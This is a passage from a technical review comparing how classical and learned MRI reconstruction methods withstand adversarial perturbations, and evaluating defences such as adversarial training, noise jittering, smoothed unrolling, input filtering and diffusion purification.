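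The methods also produced different kinds of errors. Total variation blurred fine detail and left flat patches that made knee scans look like oil paintings. The networks' images stayed sharp, but at the highest noise level they showed false ellipses in the artificial images and enhanced vessel-like structures in the knee scans. Those false structures could be more dangerous to a patient than blurring, even where the average error is smaller.

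Without an attack, classical methods had no advantage on small lesions. On 22 fastMRI knee images with annotated abnormalities, Darestani and colleagues found that E2E-VarNet reconstructed the abnormal regions most accurately, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and compressed sensing. All four methods lost a similar amount of SSIM when tested on knee scans from a different dataset. Compressed sensing has no trained weights, but its penalty weight still has to suit the data.

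### Parallel imaging

Parallel imaging has no sparsity penalty to limit noise. Zhang and colleagues attacked CG-SENSE, which solves the SENSE equations by conjugate gradients, on 15-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration (R = 4). They unrolled ten iterations of the solver and computed the perturbation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). CG-SENSE visibly failed. GRAPPA and wavelet-based compressed sensing also visibly failed under the same perturbation, although it was built for CG-SENSE, and attacks built for them could do more damage.

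Zhang and colleagues give example images but no error scores, and their attack budget limits the change to the zero-filled image. As in the earlier two-unknown example, a change of ε to that image can become a change of 100ε in a fully solved SENSE reconstruction. The scanner would have recorded the same altered k-space data if the true image had differed by 100ε, so SENSE has reconstructed those data correctly, and any method that fits the measurements closely is likely to change in the same way. The experiment therefore exposes a weakness of the scan itself, but its severity depends on the size of the k-space change, which they don't report.

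The same weakness affects networks that contain the forward operator. Zhang and colleagues attacked a whole unrolled network, then passed the perturbed input through individual parts of it. A single denoiser caused no visible change to the image, but a single data-consistency step degraded it. They concluded that the attack mainly targeted the data-consistency steps.

The MoDL formula shows how this can happen. One data-consistency step multiplies a change to the zero-filled image by 1/(s² + λ). With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, that factor is about 9, compared with 100 for SENSE. With a single coil, s = 1 at every acquired frequency, so the factor is 1/1.1 and the step slightly shrinks the change. This may explain why data consistency appeared harmful in the multi-coil test, while ItNet, which also has data-consistency steps, had the lowest errors in the single-coil test. The evidence from Zhang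 and colleagues is limited, though, because they used one example and tested each part only once.

### Artefacts that follow from accurate recovery

In *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022) argue that average error does not capture the kind of damage most likely to cause a misdiagnosis. They changed the attack of Genzel and colleagues to maximise the error inside a disk of radius 5 pixels. They repeated the search on an 8 × 8 grid of locations and kept the perturbation that caused the largest error at any pixel.

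On artificial images of ellipses, the attack caused bright isolated spikes in total variation reconstructions. The amplification factor below is the largest pixel change in the reconstruction divided by the largest pixel change in the perturbation. Alaifari and colleagues display the perturbation as an image containing only the acquired frequencies. TiraFL is a version of Tira that also learns the step from k-space to an image.

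| Perturbation, % of data norm | Total variation | Tira | TiraFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.23 | 7.29 | 7.36 |
| 1% | 5.64 | 5.91 | 5.67 |
| 2% | 5.88 | 3.20 | 3.59 |
| 4% | 6.88 | 2.38 | 2.34 |
| 10% | 5.65 | 1.80 | 1.77 |

These tests sampled about one sixth of k-space, and total variation amplified the peak by a factor of roughly six at every noise level. The factor was around 9 with about 11% of k-space sampled and around 3 with 32%. In each case it was roughly n/m, the number of pixels divided by the number of acquired samples.

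This follows from the ability of compressed sensing to recover sparse images exactly. Let δ be an image with a single pixel of height 1. Its energy is spread evenly over all n spatial frequencies. Keeping only the m acquired frequencies leaves an image r whose peak is no higher than m/n. The images x + r and x + δ have identical measurements, so a method that recovers x + δ exactly turns the small bump into the full spike:

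$$\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\|r\|_\infty} \ge \frac{n}{m}, \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|r\|_2} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

At n/m = 6, the amplification is at least 6 in the maximum norm but only about 2.4 in the Euclidean norm. For images with a fixed number of jumps, recovery theorems for randomly chosen frequencies require a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of n. If the scanner takes only that many samples, the amplification can grow without limit as the resolution increases.

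The Euclidean recovery guarantee still holds in this example, but its constant C must be at least √(n/m). The total variation reconstruction is not obviously wrong either, because the data match an image with a real spike, which a correct method should show. The networks' factors may be smaller partly because the networks are worse at recovering such details, since adding noise during training tends to reduce that ability.

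A radiologist might ignore a single bright pixel, which isn't a lesion. Alaifari and colleagues extend the argument to other shapes, but the guaranteed amplification falls as the shape gets larger. For a uniform patch of 10 pixels at n/m = 6, the lower bound is 6/10 = 0.6, so the theory doesn't guarantee amplification. The spike was also visible in the perturbation, except at very low noise levels.

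### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Coils | Attack built for | Budget | Damage measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antun and colleagues | Mostly one | Networks only | Penalty on size | Appearance | Classical methods barely affected |
| Darestani and colleagues | Several | Every method | Euclidean, up to 8% | Whole image | All vulnerable, no ranking |
| Genzel and colleagues | One | Every method | Euclidean, up to 2.5% on knees | Whole image | Networks at least as robust |
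| Zhang and colleagues | 15 | CG-SENSE and one network | Maximum norm, 1/255 of peak | Appearance | All methods failed |
| Alaifari and colleagues | One | Every method | Euclidean, 0.5–10% | Largest local error | Total variation worse above 1% |

Alaifari and colleagues provide the clearest test of how much the choice of damage measure matters, because they reused the code, network designs, type of artificial image and 40-line sampling pattern of Genzel and colleagues. At 8% noise, total variation and Tira had almost the same average error, 20.7% and 20.4%, but under the local attack total variation amplified the peak by a factor of 5.9 and Tira by 1.9. At 0.5% noise, total variation had both the lower average error and the lower peak amplification, so a study that tests only one perturbation size can give a misleading ranking.

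Perturbations built for one method also don't consistently affect another. Genzel et al. and Alaifari et al. found that perturbations built for their networks caused similar artefacts in total variation reconstructions, while those built for total variation didn't carry over to the networks. Genzel et al. take this as evidence that the perturbation had put real features into the data. Antun et al. found that perturbations built for their networks didn't cause similar artefacts in compressed sensing, so those perturbations probably exploited something specific to each network.

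Noise in the training data may explain part of this difference. Genzel and colleagues added it, and in one test an otherwise identical ItNet trained without it was much less stable. They suspect that the lack of noise caused the failures in the earlier study. But AUTOMAP failed in that study despite being trained with noise, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The sampling pattern also affects stability. When Genzel and colleagues replaced radial lines with the vertical lines of the fastMRI challenge, total variation and Tira both showed line-shaped artefacts under attack, even though the scan recorded about 23% of k-space instead of 17%. With vertical-line sampling, vertical structures lie closer to the kernel of the forward operator, so a smaller change to the data can produce them.

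Reviews have not settled whether classical methods are more stable than learned ones. In 2024, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* found no conclusive evidence that learned methods are more sensitive than sparsity-based ones. In 2026, Buğday and colleagues thought the literature leaned towards classical methods being more stable, but also saw no consensus.

### A fair comparison

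A comparison that avoids these problems would take the following steps:

1. Give every method the same multi-coil scans, sampling pattern and sensitivity maps, with a fully sampled reference for each scan.
2. Choose penalty weights and stopping rules on separate clean scans, then keep them fixed. State how much noise the network's training data contained.
3. Perturb only acquired k-space samples, with a Euclidean budget for each coil. Test several sizes, starting at the measured noise level.
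4. Attack each method through its complete algorithm, using the same objective and several random starts, until more steps no longer increase the error.
5. Run every perturbation through every method and record the worst result for each.
6. Repeat the test with random noise of the same size.
7. Report the whole-image error, the largest error in any small region and the error in annotated lesions, before and after the attack.

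Step 5 reduces the effect of a poor search for perturbations. If a perturbation built for the U-Net damages compressed sensing more than the attack designed for compressed sensing did, that attack was too weak. SENSE solved to convergence needs no search if a single Euclidean budget covers all coils, because linear algebra gives the direction that the method amplifies most.

The clean error in step 7 is necessary because a method that always returned the same grey image would be perfectly stable. For compressed sensing, the tester should repeat the comparison with several penalty weights to show how much accuracy is lost with each gain in stability.

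Darestani and colleagues come close to this protocol. They used multi-coil data, attacked every method and exchanged the perturbations between methods, but they tested only ten images, used different attack objectives and didn't measure local damage under attack. Genzel and colleagues used a common objective and several starting points, but simulated only one coil. Buğday and colleagues (2026) don't meet the protocol because they attacked only the U-Net and E2E-VarNet.

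Buğday and colleagues tried to detect their attacks by using total variation as a reference, which they assumed to be free of hallucinations. That assumption needs testing. In one example from Alaifari and colleagues, a perturbation built for the Tira network produced a similar artefact in the total variation reconstruction, where it was more severe than in the network's image. A defender who compared the two reconstructions could have taken their agreement as evidence that the false feature was real.

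## Defences that retrain the network

Attacks also succeed against classical methods, so it is better to compare a training-free defence with the same network retrained to resist perturbations. In *Training-Free Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction* (2025), another version of their paper, Saberi and colleagues claim that retraining tends to add artefacts to images from clean data, citing a study of image classifiers. In MRI experiments, retraining also worsened images from clean data, often by making them less sharp.

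### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. In its simpler form, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(z_\Omega + r;\, \theta),\; x\big)\Big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the training scans and x is the fully sampled image. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current weights, usually by PGD. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the error that the attack caused. The new weights have new weak points, so the engineer has to run a fresh attack on every batch.

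This form fits perturbed inputs only. Zero is an allowed perturbation, so the clean error can't exceed the worst-case error, but the objective gives no credit for making it any lower than that. The second form weights clean and perturbed inputs together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(z_\Omega;\, \theta),\; x\big) + \gamma \max_{\|r\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(z_\Omega + r;\, \theta),\; x\big)\Big]$$

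With γ = 0 this is ordinary training, and as γ grows it approaches the first form.

In adversarial training, the attack takes up most of the training time. Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so 20 steps plus the weight update take about 21 times as long as the update alone. Guan and Davenport (2024), in *SGD Jittering*, measured the slowdown on two unrolled MRI networks. Adversarial training cut the speed from 5.23 to 0.25 images per second for one and from 6.23 to 0.17 for the other, so a run that normally takes a day would take three to five weeks. Once trained, the network reconstructs scans as fast as a normally trained one.

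### A worked example of the trade-off

Raj and colleagues worked out exactly what adversarial training does to a linear reconstruction method. In their two-unknown example, the scanner records the second unknown at a strength of only s = 0.1, so the exact inverse multiplies its measurement by 10. If both unknowns have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the second form of adversarial training replaces that factor with

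$$q = \frac{s}{s^2 + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\epsilon^2}, \qquad s = 0.1$$

The calculation assumes that the attack uses one perturbation for all images. With γ = 1, it gives these results for the second unknown:

| ε in training | Factor q | True detail kept | Squared error, clean | Squared error, attacked at the same ε | Exact inverse, attacked at the same ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.80 | 98% | 0.0004 | 0.039 | 0.04 |
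| 0.1 | 6.67 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.82 | 18% | 0.67 | 0.97 | 9 |

Training at ε = 0.1 nearly halves the error under attack, but the reconstruction loses a third of the true detail on every clean scan. The training strength also has to match the disturbances that occur in use. Under an attack of only 0.02, the method trained at 0.1 has a squared error of 0.13, about three times that of the exact inverse.

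The first unknown stays intact because its factor of 1 is still the smaller one, so an attacker gains nothing by targeting it. Adversarial training therefore degrades the detail that the scanner records weakly. Much of this is fine detail in an MRI scan, so the training is likely to blur the image.

Raj and colleagues confirmed that a trained linear network converges to within about 2.4% of their formula. Deep networks have no such formula. In *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks*, Kouni (2025) describes the theory of unrolled networks under attack as "still in its infancy".

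Adversarial training doesn't always increase the error on clean inputs either. Raj and colleagues tested it on small images of digits and faces, using simulated random measurements that recorded the strongest direction only about twice as strongly as the weakest. Adversarial training lowered even the clean error, probably because the perturbed examples reduced overfitting. When the strongest direction was recorded eight or nine times as strongly as the weakest, the clean error was about the same with and without adversarial training.

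### Why classification is different

A classifier can in principle avoid the trade-off. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel changes by 1%, so the same training label is correct for both versions. If photos with different labels always differ by more than twice the perturbation budget, some classifier can label them all correctly under every allowed perturbation. Classifiers trained this way often lose accuracy in practice, but not because the training labels are wrong.

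Reconstruction has no such gap between answers, because images vary continuously. Guan and Davenport illustrate the problem with noiseless data y = Ax and an invertible forward operator A. After a perturbation e, the image that fits the data is

$$A^{-1}(y + e) = x + A^{-1}e$$

Adversarial training still uses the original image x as the target, so the network learns to discard A<sup>−1</sup>e, the change in the image that corresponds to the perturbation e. In another patient, that same change could be a real detail. More training data or a larger network can't remove this error, because the target is wrong for the perturbed measurements.

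The argument is weaker for real scans, which contain noise. A good reconstruction method should already be insensitive to changes the size of the noise, so training against them need not degrade its images much. It can also reject changes that don't resemble any possible anatomy. The unavoidable degradation comes from training against changes that are larger than the noise and look like real tissue.

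### Generating attacks with a second network

To avoid running PGD on every training image, Raj and colleagues train a second network, G, to produce the perturbations. G takes the measurements as input and outputs a change to them, and the two networks compete:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\|f(y;\theta) - x\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(y + G(y;\phi);\theta) - x\|^2\Big]$$

φ denotes the weights of G, and a penalty applies to perturbations above the budget. G perturbs the measurements rather than the image, so its perturbations can lie along directions that the reconstruction amplifies.

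Raj and colleagues first train the reconstruction network on clean data, because attacks on a network that can't yet reconstruct anything are uninformative and can make training diverge. They then split each batch of 128 images into four groups and update G on one group at a time, which produces stronger perturbations than a single update for the whole batch. They chose the budget by trial and error, since a large one harmed clean images and a small one gave little protection.

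The reconstruction network might learn to resist only what G produces. Raj and colleagues checked for this by running a separate gradient search on each image. Worst-case errors were lower with their method than with ordinary training, a penalty on large weights or a limit on each layer's amplification. They also retrained a CT network, and the streaks that an attack had caused in its images mostly disappeared. They didn't test MRI, so it is unknown how much the method would blur knee or brain scans.

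### Changing the training examples

Jia and colleagues applied the first form of adversarial training to MoDL, with ten PGD steps per image. They also trained a version on rotated images and images with missing or swapped patches. This version minimises the clean error plus three times the difference between the perturbed and clean reconstructions.

| Training | Clean NMSE | Clean SSIM | Attacked NMSE | Attacked SSIM | Transformed NMSE | Transformed SSIM |
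|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0013 | 0.944 | 0.4952 | 0.439 | 0.6824 | 0.758 |
| Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.896 | 0.0052 | 0.822 | 0.1294 | 0.793 |
| Adversarial with transformations | 0.0030 | 0.892 | 0.0060 | 0.814 | 0.0205 | 0.837 |

Adversarial training reduced the error under attack by a factor of 95. It also doubled the squared error on clean images, a loss of about 3 dB of PSNR. Jia and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is large for protection against changes of about 0.0001 per pixel. They tested at the same attack budget used in training, so their scores don't show how well the network resists a stronger attack. The gain on transformed images matters less, because most of those transformations don't match what would happen in a scanner.

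Calivá and colleagues trained on the small synthetic features that their search had found hard to reconstruct. They started from a trained network and gave the error around each feature ten times the weight of the whole-image error. Random search supplied the features, so the method amounts to data augmentation and avoids the expense of PGD. These are the results before and after retraining:

| Network | R | Images with a lost feature | Clean PSNR (dB) | NMSE in real lesions |
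|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 4 | 88.89% → 3.41% | 31.85 → 31.78 | 0.0521 → 0.0528 |
| U-Net | 8 | 92.96% → 13.38% | 29.85 → 29.84 | 0.0923 → 0.0910 |
| I-RIM | 4 | 10.62% → 0.01% | 32.45 → 32.48 | 0.0465 → 0.0457 |
| I-RIM | 8 | 91.00% → 2.86% | 30.95 → 30.98 | 0.0709 → 0.0711 |

Clean scores hardly changed, partly because this training has the opposite aim to ordinary adversarial training. The target image contains the added feature, so the network learns to reproduce a small change rather than ignore it. The results therefore don't show that training can make a network resist small perturbations without lowering its clean scores. A network that responds more strongly to faint details might even be easier to attack.

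The benefit also barely extended to real lesions; retraining mainly improved the kind of feature used in training. When Calivá and colleagues instead gave extra weight to annotated lesions, I-RIM's error inside them fell by about 9% at both acceleration rates. But at R = 4 the network then lost a synthetic feature on 17.39% of images, up from 10.62%.

Engineers can also vary the sampling pattern during training. Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025), in *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, shifted the sampled lines at random or moved them to where the error would grow most. They aimed to make networks work better on unfamiliar scanners, rather than to defend against attacks, but the shifts similarly reduced image quality on familiar scans. Random shifts lowered the average PSNR in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 1.74 dB, and worst-case shifts lowered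 it in seven.

### Smoothed unrolling

Smoothed unrolling (SMUG) changes how an unrolled network runs as well as how it trains. Before each denoising step, SMUG makes M copies of the current image, adds different random noise to each one, denoises them all and averages the results:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D(x_k + \eta_m), \qquad \eta_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here D is the denoiser and η<sub>m</sub> is the noise. The data-consistency step then uses the averaged image d<sub>k</sub>. If the denoiser's output jumps between two similar images, the noisy copies fall on both sides of the jump, so the average changes gradually. Training includes the same averaging, so the denoiser learns to work with noisy inputs.

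With M = 10, a ten-step network runs its denoiser 100 times per image instead of 10. Unlike adversarial training, SMUG needs this extra computation on every scan as well as during training. The noise level σ must also suit the attack, because too little noise leaves the jumps in place and too much hides fine detail.

Averaging comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is too weak to be useful here. If the denoiser's output stays between 0 and 1, an input change of Euclidean norm Δ shifts the averaged value of any pixel by at most about 0.4Δ/σ. For a change of 0.01 at every pixel of a 320 × 320 image (Δ = 3.2), this limit is no tighter than the output range itself unless σ exceeds 1.28, which is more than the whole intensity range. Any protection at realistic noise levels has to come from how the trained network behaves in practice.

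SMUG also leaves the data-consistency steps unsmoothed, and with several coils these steps can themselves amplify a perturbation. This may be one reason SMUG did much worse under PGD than under FGSM in the tests by Saberi and colleagues, though those tests don't isolate the cause.

### Training with random noise

Jittering adds Gaussian noise, instead of an attack, to the measurements during training and keeps the clean image as the target. This takes almost no extra time. Guan and Davenport measured 5.20 images per second with jittering, against 5.23 for ordinary training. They report that Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) reached about the same worst-case robustness as adversarial training by choosing the noise variance carefully, but with a significant loss of accuracy.

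In the linear example, jittering with noise variance σ² multiplies a measurement recorded at strength s by s/(s² + σ²). For s = 0.1 and σ² = 0.005, that factor is 6.67, the same factor that adversarial training gave at ε = 0.1. If every direction is recorded at the same strength, as in plain denoising, a single noise level reproduces adversarial training completely.

The match fails when the strengths differ. For example, a third unknown recorded at a strength of 0.2 has an exact factor of 5. This is below 6.67, so an attacker has no reason to target it and adversarial training leaves its factor unchanged. Jittering lowers the factor to 4.44, which loses 11% of that detail without improving worst-case robustness. Undersampled MRI records different directions at very different strengths, so jittering is likely to be a less efficient defence there than in denoising.

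Guan and Davenport's alternative, SGD jittering, leaves the measurements clean and adds noise inside the network. It takes its name from stochastic gradient descent, an optimisation method that follows noisy gradients. Each step of their unrolled network becomes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\big(E_\Omega^H(E_\Omega x_k - y_\Omega) + g_\theta(x_k) + w_k\big)$$

where α is the step size, g<sub>θ</sub> is the learned part and w<sub>k</sub> is fresh random noise. The noise is present only during training. Because the measurements still match the target image, the network doesn't learn to ignore real differences in the data.

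Guan and Davenport argue mathematically that the noise acts as a penalty on abrupt changes in g<sub>θ</sub>. They prove that SGD jittering handles small random perturbations at least as well as ordinary training. Their theorems cover only denoising and don't address worst-case attacks, so the evidence for MRI is experimental.

The experiments used single-coil fastMRI knee scans at R = 4 and PGD attacks on the measurements with a Euclidean budget of 1. Guan and Davenport also tested knee images with a giant cell tumour, which the training data didn't contain. In the gradient network, the learned part supplies a correction as in the formula above. In the proximal network, it processes the image after each data step, and the noise goes into its input. The scores are PSNR in decibels:

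| Training | Gradient: clean | Gradient: attacked | Gradient: tumour | Proximal: clean | Proximal: attacked | Proximal: tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.21 | 25.68 | 29.92 | 27.93 | 22.82 | 29.39 |
| Adversarial | 27.68 | 27.17 | 27.74 | 27.20 | 26.78 | 27.13 |
| Jittered measurements | 28.18 | 25.05 | 29.97 | 24.88 | 24.44 | 25.85 |
| Jittered steps | 28.22 | 26.77 | 30.36 | 28.15 | 27.56 | 29.76 |

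Adversarial training lowered scores by 0.5 to 0.7 dB on ordinary knee scans but by more than 2 dB on the tumour images, where it smoothed away fine detail. An average over typical scans can therefore understate the loss for patients with unusual findings. However, the tumour images come from a published case study, so this evidence is probably from only one patient. Limiting how much each layer of the gradient network could amplify its input gave nearly the same scores as adversarial training, including a 2 dB loss on the tumour images.

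SGD jittering kept the clean and tumour scores at least as high as ordinary training did, and recovered 1.1 dB under attack in the gradient network and 4.7 dB in the proximal one. Training was almost as fast as normal. These results suggest that a network can gain some robustness without losing sharpness, because ordinary training leaves it more sensitive than it needs to be.

However, the attack on the gradient network was fairly mild. It lowered the ordinary network's PSNR by 2.5 dB, compared with 26 dB for Jia and colleagues' attack on MoDL. The best noise level also varied with the attack strength in a denoising test, so jittering still requires choosing a strength in advance.

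In the proximal results, SGD jittering scored 0.8 dB higher than adversarial training under attack on the test scans, even though perfect adversarial training should give the lowest worst-case error on the training scans. Either adversarial training fell well short of its optimum, it generalised poorly, or the attack missed the worst perturbations for the jittered network.

### Choosing a retrained network for comparison

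A network's size may affect how much accuracy it loses on clean inputs when it is retrained. Mądry and colleagues found that classifiers need more capacity to learn from perturbed examples than from clean ones. If the same is true of reconstruction networks, MoDL's small size may have contributed to the doubled error on clean inputs that Jia and colleagues found. Bernhardt, Kolbitsch and Kofler (2026) address the relation between robustness and capacity in *Model-Based Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction*. They presented the work at a conference in May 2026, but the full abstract isn't open to the public until May 2028.

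A tester can reduce the effect of network size by retraining the same network that the training-free defence protects. The tester should also retrain it at several values of ε and compare scores under attack at equal clean accuracy. Suppose a network retrained at a low ε scores 35 dB on clean data and 30 dB under attack, while one retrained at a higher ε scores 33 dB and 32 dB. A training-free defence that scores 34 dB and 31 dB looks better than the first under attack and the second on clean data, but a network retrained at an intermediate ε might match it on both. At 21 times the usual training time, adversarially training four networks would take as much computation as training 84 ordinary ones.

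## Filtering, randomising or purifying the input without retraining

A defence can avoid retraining by changing the network's input, or by running the network several times and combining the results. Most such defences rely on perturbations being different from anatomy, for example fainter or more finely patterned. They therefore tend to remove real detail that is equally faint or fine.

### JPEG compression

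JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. A lower quality setting uses larger steps, so more of the weak patterns round to zero.

JPEG expects values of zero or more, but the pixels of MRI images are complex numbers. Saberi and colleagues therefore split each zero-filled image into four, holding the positive and negative parts of the real and imaginary components. For example, a pixel of −0.3 + 0.2i becomes 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. They then compress the four images separately, recombine them and pass the result to the network.

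JPEG's rounding reliably removes a perturbation only where the clean image has little signal. Suppose the rounding step is 0.05 and the perturbation adds 0.01 to every pattern. A pattern with a clean strength of 0 still rounds to 0, but one with a strength of 0.07 rounds to 0.10 instead of 0.05, which makes the change five times larger. If the clean strengths are spread evenly between multiples of 0.05, one pattern in five jumps like this, so the average change is still 0.01. The patterns near zero also include faint texture and the edges of small lesions, which JPEG erases even when the scan hasn't been attacked.

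### Total-variation denoising

Total-variation denoising looks for an image z that is close to the perturbed input z<sub>p</sub> but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\min_z \; \|z_p - z\|_2^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(z)$$

Unlike total-variation reconstruction, this filter doesn't use the forward operator. It only cleans the zero-filled image before the network processes it.

The weight β determines how large or strong a feature must be to survive. On a flat background, the filter lowers the contrast of a square of width a pixels by 2β/a. With β = 0.01, a single pixel loses 0.02, so the filter removes a one-pixel change of 0.01, whether it is a perturbation or real detail. A square 10 pixels wide loses only 0.002, so a broad perturbation would mostly survive.

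Saberi and colleagues set the weight to 0.01 and stop after five iterations, because stronger filtering would also alter the aliasing. MoDL's data-consistency step assumes that its input is the zero-filled image of some set of measurements. With one coil, such an image contains nothing at the skipped frequencies. If the filter introduces an error e at a skipped frequency, the step returns d + e/λ there instead of the denoiser's value d. With λ = 0.1, the error becomes ten times as large, and every data-consistency step adds it again. JPEG compression can cause the same problem.

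### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to many copies of the measurements, reconstructs each copy and averages the images:

$$g(y_\Omega) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(E_\Omega^H(y_\Omega + \xi),\, E_\Omega;\, \theta)\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

*Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023) notes that this method builds a new model around a fixed one, whereas jittering is a way of training a model.

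Smoothing averages the reconstructions from several noisy copies of the input. An attack tunes its perturbation to the network's behaviour near one input. The noise moves each copy away from that input, so the perturbation often has less effect, or has different effects that partly cancel in the average. This works only if the network's response is nonlinear. For a linear method B, measurements y and zero-mean noise ξ, the average of B(y + w + ξ) is B(y + w), so the full effect of the perturbation w remains. Smoothing therefore doesn't reduce the effect of a perturbation on SENSE, which is linear, or the amplification within a single data-consistency step.

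The main setting is the noise level. Saberi and colleagues averaged 50 copies and tried six noise variances on attacked knee scans:

| Noise variance | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 16.30 | 0.486 |
| 0.01 | 22.92 | 0.622 |
| 0.02 | 23.05 | 0.628 |
| 0.05 | 24.09 | 0.670 |
| 0.1 | 27.38 | 0.777 |
| 0.2 | 30.71 | 0.858 |
| 0.3 | 29.65 | 0.851 |

Even at the best setting, the images were extensively blurred. With this much noise, the denoiser also suppresses faint detail. Averaging more copies reduces the remaining noise but can't restore detail missing from every copy. The 50 reconstructions also take about two minutes, based on the 0.04 minutes that Saberi and colleagues report for a single pass through an adversarially trained network of the same design.

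Smoothing did less well in earlier tests. Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *SMUG*, found that smoothing the whole reconstruction was ineffective for MRI, so they moved the averaging inside the network. Alkhouri, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Robust Deep MRI Reconstruction*, gained only about 0.9 dB from smoothing under PGD attack. They used 10 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, nominally a tenth of the weakest noise in the table, which may explain much of the difference.

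### The three methods on one network

Saberi and colleagues compared all three methods with their own cyclic method on the modified MoDL, using the same attacked knee scans:

| Defence | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.30 | 0.486 |
| Total-variation denoising | 16.36 | 0.488 |
| JPEG compression | 17.29 | 0.509 |
| Randomised smoothing | 30.71 | 0.858 |
| Cyclic method | 35.14 | 0.921 |

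The total-variation filter was so weak that it hardly changed the result. Saberi and colleagues give a good reason for not using a stronger filter, but they report no scores for one. They also don't state the JPEG quality setting, so another setting might have done better. They tested randomised smoothing more fairly, since its score in the comparison is the best of the six in the tuning table.

On this test, smoothing without retraining scored higher than SMUG (28.22 dB) but lower than adversarial training (33.99 dB). SMUG used only 10 copies and a noise level of 0.01, so this result doesn't show that averaging inside the network is a worse approach.

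The winning method's developers made the comparison, and it omits how the filters perform against an attack designed to get through them and how each filter affects clean scans. A hospital would need to know both. It can't tell which scans contain a harmful disturbance, so it would have to filter all of them, and a blur that is acceptable on a badly damaged image may be unacceptable on a good one.

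### What a smoothing guarantee covers

Randomised smoothing became popular for classifiers because it comes with a proof. A smoothed classifier returns the label that wins the most votes among the noisy copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below R can change this label, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

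Here p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities of the winning label and the runner-up, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 1.28σ. No perturbation within that radius changes the label.

An image has no such margin, since even a slight shift in the average alters some pixel values. A guarantee for images can therefore only limit how far the output moves. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) defines this goal, for a network that outputs a single number, as finding the largest perturbation that keeps the smoothed output within a chosen distance of its clean value. The basic limit for one pixel of a reconstruction, the 0.4Δ/σ mentioned with SMUG, is too loose to be useful.

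*FS-IQA* (2025) describes taking the median of the noisy outputs instead of the mean, so that a few extreme values matter less. If the perturbation's norm equals the noise's standard deviation, σ, the attacked median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs for the clean input. But at a noise variance of 0.2, a change of 0.01 at every pixel has a norm of about 7σ, and the permitted range then covers practically every possible output.

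*Center Smoothing* (2021) smooths the output as a whole by taking the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Suppose a ball of radius R around the clean centre still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed perturbation. The smallest ball for the perturbed input then has a radius of at most R. Since it contains at least half of the same outputs, the two balls must overlap, so their centres are at most 2R apart.

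Even a tight bound of this kind would limit only the total change. A limit of 2 on the Euclidean norm permits a change of about 0.006 at every pixel of a 320 × 320 image, which nobody would notice, but it also permits a change of 0.2 throughout a 10 × 10 patch, which could look like a lesion. The bound also applies to the difference between two smoothed images, so it holds even if smoothing has erased a real tear from both.

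The type of noise also limits the guarantee. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness only within Euclidean balls, while most attacks on the zero-filled image bound the perturbation by its maximum norm.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. Starting from pure noise, it can generate a new image. Alkhouri and colleagues instead start from the suspect zero-filled image:

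1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen level.
2. Remove some of the noise with a pretrained diffusion model.
3. Pull the image towards the acquired k-space data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the added noise is gone, then pass the image to MoDL.

The main setting is the amount of noise. A longer version of the paper, *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification*, uses a schedule with 500 levels and stops at level 150. By its formula, the noise at that level has a standard deviation of about 0.24, roughly 120 times the attack budget of 0.002 in the main tests. PSNR peaked near this level and fell at higher ones because the added noise began to destroy the image's structure.

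The noise seems strong enough to bury the perturbation completely, but the perturbation is spread over about 100,000 pixels. Alkhouri and colleagues measure how different the noisy clean image and the noisy attacked image still are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\|r\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

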